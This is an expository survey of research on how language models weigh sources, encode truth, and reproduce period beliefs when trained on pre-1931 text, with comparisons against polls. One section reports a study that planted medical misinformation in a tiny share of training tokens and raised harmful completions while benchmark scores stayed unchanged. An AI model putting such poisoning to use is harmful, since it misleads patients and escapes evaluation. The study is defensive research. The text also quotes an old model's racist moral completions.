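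The newspaper version won 63.9% of the time against the novel and 60.7% against social media. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and correctly spelled text beat misspelled text 59.5% of the time. The probability was split with only one false alternative, so the problem with pairwise comparisons doesn't arise here. Newspapers still won when the researchers wrote the test sentences like a novel, so matching style alone doesn't explain the result. In the Pythia family, larger models favoured newspapers more strongly.

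The people don't exist, so neither biography is true and the preference must come from the style. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour styles whose claims tend to agree with other text. To test this, they added plain biographies of some of the people that matched the claims made in one style or the other, then checked which style the model preferred for the rest. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the plain biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and the model favoured novels when they supported novels nine times out of ten.

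The same thing happened when texts opened with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The model came to favour the group of newspapers whose claims the other biographies usually supported. It could also learn that volumes of a publication numbered below 1,000 were more reliable than later ones. *Taken out of context (2023)* reports a similar result with two invented news sources that described chatbots differently. When one source matched the other evidence in the training text 75%, 90% or 100% of the time, the model learned to give that source's answer.

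*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) examines whether a source's record affects how much a model later learns from it. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B on questions and answers about them. Other training texts stated whom each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two random strings. Statements after one string always matched the questions and answers, and statements after the other never did.

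The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions to check them against. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their statements had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. But when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on aliases whose statements had carried a string it had not seen before than on those with the reliable string. The researchers could not explain this result.

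In all these experiments, a source counts as reliable if the rest of the training text agrees with it. For most everyday facts, text that agrees with most other text is also true. But if newspapers and encyclopedias had repeated for decades that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, a model that learned this way would favour the myth because of its respectable style.

Repetition can also change which source a model prefers when the conflict is in the prompt instead of the training text. *Whose Facts Win? (2026)* gave models tables with conflicting information, such as one table from a civil registry and two copies of a different table from the same social media user. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened their bias towards the repeated table but did not fully restore their usual ranking of sources.

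### Truthful and untruthful authors in arithmetic

If the same authors are reliable on many subjects, a model could use what they write on one subject to predict whether they will be right on another. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn this way to distinguish true statements from false ones without anyone labelling them. In their account, authors who tend to be truthful share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and the model groups these authors into a truthful persona that it uses when the context suggests such an author.

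To test this, they trained a small network on equations from simulated authors. Each equation started with a symbol for its author, followed by two numbers, an invented operator and a result. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, so that 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time.

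The network was tested on new authors, whose equations in the training text used only three of the four operators. When the training text also contained a group of consistently truthful authors, the network predicted that a new author who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth, and that an untruthful one would stay untruthful. In another version of the text, the authors who used all four operators were each truthful on only two of them, with little overlap. The network predicted false results on the fourth operator for the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about that operator.

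The network was trained on the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but it could extend truthfulness to a new case only when the same authors were truthful throughout. Even then, it had learned which authors agree with one another, and nothing in the training text marked their answers as true. Joshi and colleagues picked the true meaning of each operator at random, and swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have left the text unchanged. Simple classifiers could also read both the true and the false result from the network's internal state, whichever author it was imitating.

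The task is easier in the simulation than on the web. Each equation names its author, whereas a model usually has to infer the author from the text. Reliable authors in the real world also don't agree on everything.

Joshi and colleagues also tested their idea on Alpaca, a larger model already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 164. The facts in the training questions didn't help answer the test questions, so any improvement had to come from something more general. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

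| Extra training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training on the same number of ordinary questions from TriviaQA or MS MARCO did not make Alpaca more truthful, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise from 39% to 74%. A quarter of the original training questions was enough for nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that the fine-tuning brought out something the model had already learned. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions left out of the training set. Before Alpaca answered, a classifier could predict from its internal state whether the answer would be truthful, though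 only somewhat better than chance.

Either a truthful persona or a habit of denying things would explain these results. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and Namjoo and colleagues later showed how much such clues reveal about the right answers. The last column, which covers 83 questions from a different set of misconceptions, is the better test. Training on true answers raised truthfulness there by only five percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 11, while training on false answers lowered it by 23 points. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new questions is therefore stronger than the evidence for truthfulness. Because Alpaca had already been post-trained, neither result shows what a base model would do.

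### False statements that cluster together

A model may be able to recognise unreliable text even without a named author or a distinctive style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) assume in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a passage says that the moon landing was a hoax, the next sentence is more likely than usual to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first statement as false can therefore predict the second better.

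The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certainly true or certainly false. They marked 2.09% of the 71,274 events as false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but this happened 0.09% of the time. Finding one false event in an article therefore roughly doubles the chance that another event there is false, from about 2% to about 4%.

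The news figures are weak support for the assumption that errors cluster. In this kind of annotation, "certainly false" probably means that the article reports an event as not having happened, such as a strike that the union called off. An entirely accurate article can contain many such events. The assumption is still plausible for conspiracy websites.

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy version of such text to see what a model would learn from it. Each example has two subjects and an attribute for each, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability r, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from a list of A attributes.

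The penalty for predicting the second attribute depends on whether the model uses the first. Suppose r is 0.8 and A is large. A model that knows the facts but ignores the first attribute gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8 and each wrong one about 0.2/A. A model that uses the first attribute to tell whether the example is true or false gives the correct second attribute a probability of 1 in true examples and gives every attribute 1/A in false ones.

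| Kind of example | Share of examples | Penalty, ignoring the first attribute | Penalty, using it | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| False | 0.2 | ln A + 1.61 | ln A | 1.61 |

The average reduction in loss is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. When a fraction r of the examples are true, it is −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is largest, at 0.69, when half are true. With 99% true examples it is only 0.06, but training still achieved it. A small network learned the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was wrong. Its internal state did not clearly separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 steps. Around then, the network also became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was false. When every example was true, the separation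 never developed.

Log loss can therefore teach a model to distinguish true statements from false ones, but the model then uses the distinction to fit false text better, by giving the correct answer a lower probability after a falsehood. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer to the next one a probability about four and a half times lower than after two true ones.

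"True" has a limited meaning here too, since a subject's true attribute in the toy text is whichever one usually appears with it. If most of the text paired knuckle cracking with arthritis, the network would treat that pairing as true and a correction as a sign of an unreliable passage.

### A small amount of medical misinformation

The experiments so far mostly used invented facts. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues put false medical claims into a language model's training text to test how much damage planted misinformation could do. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training text with misinformation raised the rate of harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* specifies that the 0.001% refers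 to training tokens.

A tiny share of misinformation can matter because a language model's probabilities depend on how common a claim is in a given context, not in the training text as a whole. Suppose a training set has 10 billion tokens, of which 300,000 are about a particular vaccine. Adding 100,000 tokens of misinformation about that vaccine, equal to 0.001% of the training set, would make a quarter of the text on the subject misinformation. A general medical exam might include no questions about the vaccine and so miss the effect.

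The prompts in the study were adversarial, so the 4.8% doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get harmful answers. Alber and colleagues also checked the model's output against a structured database of medical knowledge. This check found 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. It works because the database provides a standard of truth from outside the training text.

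### When truth has an advantage at equal frequency

A correct answer seems to have an advantage over equally common errors mainly when the errors are unpredictable. Krestnikov also tested mixtures in which errors outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86M model gave it 36%. With two errors for every correct solution, the model gave it 45% instead of 33%. The advantage did not shrink as errors became more common.

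When a consistent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, however, models favoured the false solution on 72% of problems, and when it produced 80%, they favoured it on 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by copying 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as always replacing France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. As with the problems, models trained on equal amounts of both versions showed no preference for the original.

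Varied errors can also make a model's most likely answer correct even when most of its training text is wrong. If 30% of writers give the right answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over 10 wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common, because each wrong one gets only 7%. In Krestnikov's tests, the 86M model wrote the correct answer to 53% of new problems after training with random errors and to 36% after training with a false rule. Such a gap can arise even if the model's probabilities only match how often each answer appears in the training text, with no preference for true ones.

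Widespread misconceptions are closer to the false rule than to random errors, because the people who repeat them mostly say the same thing. People who are wrong about knuckle cracking nearly all say it causes arthritis, whereas people who get a birthday wrong may each give a different date. If the myth and its correction were equally common, these experiments give little reason to expect a base model to favour the correction without a clue in the context, such as a reliable source or a run of true statements. The clue would help only if the training text associated it with the correction, so a formal style would not help if formal texts repeated the myth. The evidence on random errors and false rules comes from Krestnikov's models, which had at most about 3 billion parameters and were trained largely on artificial maths, where a model can work out the right answer from other examples.

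## Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on old books and newspapers is a more natural version of the experiments in which researchers write the training text themselves. People who wrote before 1931 believed many false things and couldn't know what would happen later. A model trained only on their writing learns to match the frequencies in its text, as any other base model does. If it treats different things as facts, that is mainly because its text is different.

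### talkie and the 1913 model

The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

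They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Comparing the two models comes close to a controlled experiment, although the training texts differ in quality and subject matter as well as date. The twin did better on knowledge questions, but removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

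*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its 54 billion training tokens date from 1700 to 1913, and almost 98% of them come from books in Harvard's library. The researchers also built its token vocabulary from the old text, to keep modern words out.

Economic historians in Zurich have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Their *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) argues that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's knowledge of what came later, so the only remedy is to leave the later text out of training.

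### Checking for later text

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents containing word sequences that looked too recent. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also learned some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

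Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes, then tested for leaks by asking about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines that a modern Gemini model could describe and date correctly. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict test required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed test required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of events each model recalled, using post-trained versions of the three largest models.

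| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3B | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2B | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13B | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

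The low figures for events after the cutoff are most reassuring about leakage for talkie, because it recalls a good share of earlier events. TypewriterLM fails the strict test on about 94% of the events it could have read about, so it would probably fail on most leaked events too.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their likely sources, which were volumes that the library's records dated by the year their series started. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, probably because its training text included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

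Old Chinese texts are even harder to date, because the open collections have no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, describes a first attempt that dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. It assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu rebuilt the collection and searched it for later text, using signs that the cleaning rules had not used. The search still found notes from 1914 and 1921, and four whole books that may have been written after 1840.

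### Surprise at later events

Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a description of an event. They usually report this in bits per byte, which is the base-2 log loss divided by the length of the text in bytes. Each extra bit of total log loss means the model assigned the text half the probability.

Levine and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* through talkie. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On the Wikipedia events, TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.60 after it. Over a 100-character description, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the later description more than 100 billion times less probable. A modern Llama model's surprisal stayed fairly flat across the same centuries.

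High surprise at a sentence doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats the event as false. A sentence about a television broadcast would surprise a model trained on text up to 1913 partly because it contains unfamiliar words. Luo and colleagues also found that surprise starts to rise shortly before the cutoff. This may be because people go on writing about an event for decades, so text that ends in 1913 contains little about 1912.

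Liu compared two small models with the same architecture to separate the effect of the training text from that of the test. One model learned from text up to 1840, and the other from the same text plus 2.7% more, mainly court records and books from later reigns. Liu tested both on histories that were in neither model's training text, and divided each model's surprise by that of a modern model to allow for passages that are hard for any model. By this measure, events after 1840 were 1.33 times as surprising as events up to 1820 for the first model, and 1.16 times for the second. The two models' scores were within 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

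The extra text therefore changed the model's predictions for the years it covered and barely affected its predictions for other years. But the method measures how much text about a period was in a model's training data, so it can't establish an exact cutoff year. It also missed the late material that Liu's search had found.

### Old science, unknown events and old values

A model trained only on old text can disagree with us because the text's writers were wrong, because they had different values, or because something happened after they wrote.

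The clearest example of a model repeating outdated science is a tiny one with 17.7 million parameters, whose training text stops at 1543, the year Copernicus published his case that the Earth goes round the Sun. *presci-6L256d* reports that the model generates imitative falsehoods, such as that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos and that medicine should follow the theory of humours, in which illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The model can barely keep a paragraph together, so its output is only an illustration. The studies by Levine and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues tested knowledge of events rather than outdated science, so they don't show how often larger models repeat the mistakes of their period.

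Models trained only on old text sometimes make false statements that people of the time did not believe. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what a wheel is, it described a disk turned by a locomotive that carries passengers along a track. People in 1913 knew that carts had wheels too. The model may have answered this way because its training text often discusses railways, or it may have made a mistake.

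*Unknown events.* When asked whether there would be a second world war, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes the answer, which also included a warning about possible flashpoints between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. This error differs in kind from describing an Earth-centred cosmos, because text from before 1931 contains forecasts of war and peace but not the outcome. A well-calibrated forecaster could have thought war unlikely and been unlucky. One answer is also poor evidence that the training data contained no later text, since talkie learned some facts about that war.

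Talkie's description of 2026 included steamships that take ten days between London and New York, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. The ten-day figure makes more sense as a product of the whole training collection than of its last year. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested talkie before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, he reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* Asked who was president, talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and once named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Each man was president when some of the training text was written. That text covers a century of writers, and a short question doesn't indicate which decade to answer from.

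*Old values.* In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about moral questions with a verdict and a reason. The models took opposite sides on 10. In talkie's completions, interracial marriage was "unsuccessful" because racial differences were "hostile to harmony", and hitting a misbehaving child was "justifiable" because it prevented worse behaviour.

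The researchers sampled each sentence 25 times. The reasons almost never repeated, but most sentences had a clear majority verdict. On euthanasia and hitting children, talkie's verdicts were divided. GPT-5.5 often gave no verdict, so the researchers forced it to choose a side. Post-training has also shaped its values as well as its text, so the 10 disagreements can't all be attributed to the change of text. Yakura and colleagues point out that the modern twin would be a fairer comparison.

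Calibration to the truth has no agreed meaning for moral judgments, because new evidence can't settle them in the way it can show that a claim about the planets is false. Calibration to text still has an agreed meaning, because the share of writers who approved of something is a fact about the text.

### Scoring a model on how well it represents the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give the right probabilities to what people of a period wrote. Its 866 questions come from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, newspapers, textbooks and trial records.

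Each question describes a context. One is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. That answer, taken from Basu's book, is that Indians themselves introduced Western education first. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay with deciding the matter in favour of English education. That answer would have been correct if the question had been about the report's view.

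For models whose probabilities are available, the researchers compare the probability of the correct answer with those of several wrong ones. They summarise the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Suppose a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. A model that gives the correct answer 0.6 and each wrong one 0.1 has one squared gap of 0.16 and four of 0.01, so it scores 0.04. A model that gives all five answers 0.2 scores 0.16.

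| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing in a given context | Filling gaps in passages | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie, base | 44.0% | 24.9% | 39.5% | 0.1574 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old text | 34.4% | 14.9% | 36.2% | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.0% | 8.8% | 10.8% | 0.1607 |
| talkie's modern twin | 34.1% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.1628 |

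The percentages show how often the correct answer got the highest probability. The base version of talkie did best in every column, and its twin did much worse with the same architecture and amount of computation. Part of the gap comes from style. An 1888 medical textbook called the ventricular stroke the "real cause" of blood flow, whereas a modern model might call the heart's contraction its "primary driver". A model trained on the web may give the second wording a higher probability even though both make the same claim about the heart.

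All the Brier scores are close to 0.16, the score of the hypothetical model that guesses among five answers. That is only an approximate baseline because the number of answers varies between questions, but Underwood and colleagues also conclude that no model is good enough yet to support research into how a period's writing changed.

To score perfectly, a model would have to match the period's writers, including their errors. Suppose 90% of London physicians writing in 1840 blamed cholera on bad air, and a question asks what such a physician would have written. A model calibrated to that text gives "bad air" a probability of 0.9. Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, so a model that used modern medical knowledge and gave "bad air" 0.05 would score worse.

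Modern commercial models did far better than talkie when they wrote their own answers. On knowledge questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96 out of 100 and the post-trained talkie scored 23. Writing one convincing period answer is a different skill from giving every answer the probability it had at the time.

### Whose text survives

Even a perfect model of surviving text would be a poor guide to what most people thought. Breen asked talkie 70 times for its profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Göttlich and colleagues relay a warning that history models also inherit biases from which archives survived and which of those were digitised.

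Opinion polls give a rough check. Eight of the 12 moral questions used by Yakura and colleagues came from early Gallup polls, and talkie's majority verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. The mismatches could mean that writers differed from the public, but opinion may also have changed between the training text and the polls, which date from 1936 to 1969.

Transcription errors also weaken the models. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. If talkie lacks a fact, the fact may have been in its training text but too garbled to learn. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

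Fine-tuning can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to chat using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, then used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, the smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of online list articles. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from the historical passage they were based on and a short list of common function words, but Claude still wrote some of the questions. Results from the base versions are therefore better evidence about the effect of old text.

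### Errors that nobody has recognised yet

Today's training text must also contain widespread errors that nobody has noticed. A base model calibrated to that text would give them high probabilities, just as a model of sixteenth-century text does with the Earth-centred cosmos. We can mark the old model's mistakes, but an answer key written today would probably count the unnoticed errors as true. Web pages correct the knuckle-cracking myth, so a model can learn that it is false, but there are no such corrections for an error that nobody has recognised.

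We can't use the old models' error rate to estimate how common such errors are today, because researchers in many fields now have better evidence and the web contains far more disagreement than one library. Today's assistants have also had post-training, though human raters won't reward a correction they think is wrong.

A model can also write things that its training text doesn't contain. Levine and colleagues gave a few examples of Python code to models trained on pre-1931 text, and the models wrote some correct new programs. All of these were single lines or small changes to the examples, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign to reverse a cipher. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even if it could, its training would not reward it for giving the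 new theory in an ordinary physics passage, because writers of the time would have given the old one.

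## Contested questions and comparisons with opinion surveys

People writing in the same period also disagree. A base model calibrated to their text gives each side a probability equal to its share of the writing, whatever they disagree about. But only some kinds of disagreement allow a comparison between that probability and the truth.

Writers on the death penalty, for example, argue about all of these:

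- *Whether murder is more common in the United States than in 1990.* Official counts can answer this, however many people believe the opposite.
- *Whether executions deter murder.* This has an answer too, but researchers still dispute what the evidence shows.
- *Whether a state should execute anyone.* This is a question of value, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a truth for an answer to match.

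An evaluator can check the claim about the murder rate now, but needs better evidence to check the claim about deterrence. In the meantime, the evaluator could test the model on similar questions that research has since settled. For the question of value, even people who believe in moral truths have no set of correct answers that both sides accept.

On open empirical questions, the share of writers on one side isn't the probability that they are right, even if all of them are experts. Suppose ten researchers each think there is a 60% chance that executions have no effect on the murder rate, and each writes that executions probably have no effect. All ten writers are then on the same side, although each is only 60% confident.

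### Three sources of a 60/40 split

Suppose a base model reads the start of an unsigned letter to a local newspaper about closing the high street to cars. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the writer is in favour and 0.4 that the writer is against. At least three situations could produce these numbers.

In this town, 60% of letters are in favour. The split is the same among cyclists and shopkeepers, so knowing who wrote a letter wouldn't help predict its position.

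Suppose a letter's author is unidentified. Cyclists write 62.5% of the letters and are in favour 90% of the time, while shopkeepers write the rest and are in favour 10% of the time. The probability that the letter is in favour is then 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the letter goes on to complain about the lack of bicycle racks, the probability should rise towards 0.9.

In the case of ignorance, the training text contains nothing about this town. In 62.5% of the towns it does cover, 90% of letters are in favour, and in the rest only 10% are. The average share across towns is again 0.6, but the true share in this town is probably close to either 90% or 10%.

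The 0.6 alone does not show which situation applies. It is the correct share of letters in favour if the letter writers are divided or unidentified. But if the model had little training text about the town, 0.6 is correct only as an average over many towns, and more text about this one would change it.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

Researchers call uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from variety in the text itself aleatoric. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a coin. A calibrated model may assign heads a probability of 50% because it has identified the coin as fair, or because it can't distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails.

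Their solution is to train the model on two independent answers to each prompt and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model already knows how the answers divide, seeing one doesn't help. If it doesn't know, the extra answer improves its prediction. For an answer y, they calculate

epistemic variance = p(y) × (p(y | one answer was y) − p(y))

In the town with divided authors, the model's probability that the next letter is in favour stays at 0.6 after it sees a letter in favour, so the variance is zero. In the unfamiliar town, one letter in favour raises the probability that the town is mostly favourable from 62.5% to about 94%, and the probability that the next letter is in favour rises from 0.6 to 0.85. The variance is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Its square root, 0.39, is the typical gap between the model's 0.6 and the town's true share.

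The method treats uncertainty about who wrote a letter the same way as disagreement among authors, provided that the two letters come from separately chosen writers. If the same person wrote both, the first letter would help predict the second, even for a model with perfect information about the town.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous images, an artificial language and a navigation task. The method is hard to apply to ordinary training text, which usually contains only one continuation of each passage. According to *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), a model trained on single answers can estimate only its total uncertainty. Splitting the total requires either pairs of answers or assumptions about how the data arose.

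Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, assumed that a larger model comes closer to the true frequencies of text. If the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was unsure of the next token and the 65-billion-parameter one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. This could happen after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which almost any well-informed writer would continue the same way. If both models were unsure, as they could be after "Vänern is", which has many natural continuations, they counted the small model's uncertainty as variety in the text.

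Simple classifiers could predict the category from the small model's internal state alone. Given one token of each kind from new Wikipedia articles, they ranked the two correctly more than 90% of the time. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the larger model has gaps in its knowledge too. Its predictions also reflect what people write, which may be false. If it confidently predicted a popular myth, the method would count the smaller model's uncertainty about the myth as ignorance.

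### Comparing a model's answers with a poll

Opinion polls measure the share of people who choose each answer, so researchers can compare those shares with a model's probabilities. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They gave nine models each question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. They then left out any option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to total 1.

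They compared the result with the poll using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Here is an invented question with four ordered answers.

| Answer | Poll | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal | 40% | 60% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 20% |
| Not too much | 20% | 10% |
| Not at all | 10% | 10% |

Matching the poll requires moving 10% of the model's probability one step, from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", and another 10% two steps, to "not too much". The distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. With four answers it can be at most 3, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The score depends on the order of the answers. If everyone in the poll said "a great deal", a model that put all its probability on "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and one that put it all on "not at all" would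 score 0.

The table shows average scores for two base models and one post-trained model from OpenAI.

| Group | ada, base | davinci, base | text-davinci-003, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

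The base models came closer to every group in the table than the post-trained model, text-davinci-003, did. The base models matched moderates and people on low incomes best, while text-davinci-003 leaned towards liberals and people on high incomes. Even the least typical of 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public than any of the nine models.

The post-trained model did badly partly because it typically gave one option a probability above 99%, as it did for approval of Joe Biden as president. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. Post-training had a similar effect on exam questions, where it made models too confident.

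### Scores that even answers would earn

The base models' scores are less impressive than they look, because a model with no information would also score well. On the invented question, a model that gave every answer 25% would score 0.83.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that base models behave much like this. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey on subjects such as health insurance and income. All the models' answers depended heavily on how the options were labelled and ordered, and many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. Swapping "male" and "female" could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

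To remove this effect, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models, regardless of size, then divided their probability almost evenly among the options on every question. For example, most people say no when the survey asks whether they have given birth in the past year, but the base models divided almost evenly between yes and no. Post-trained models varied more between questions without getting consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

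A model that always spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to agree most with the groups whose own answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew polls, those groups were people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that base models had seemed to represent best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent badly, gave the least even answers. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that different base models resemble the same groups because they learn from similar writers on the internet. The models' even answers are a simpler explanation, so the group scores are weak evidence about whose writing the models learned from.

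A base model that divides its probability fairly evenly among the answers to a survey question may still be well calibrated to text. The web contains few completed census forms, and a lettered question followed by "Answer:" looks more like an exam than a person's reply to a pollster. A perfect text model might also give fairly even probabilities if the prompt said nothing about the person answering.

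### Base models as simulated people

In the Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that researchers who want to simulate people should use base models. Kang thinks many of the failures that others have blamed on language models in general come from asking an assistant to play a person.

If a model is calibrated to text, its average log loss should be the same on text that people wrote as on text that it generated. The table gives one piece of evidence from ordinary conversation, the log loss per token for replies on Reddit.

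| Model | Own replies | Human replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 1.19 | 4.45 |

The base models gave slightly higher probability to tokens in human replies than to tokens in their own, so their probabilities were somewhat too spread out. The post-trained Qwen model had a much larger error in the opposite direction, with probabilities that were too concentrated. It typically gave a token in a human reply about 1/26 of the probability it gave a token in its own.

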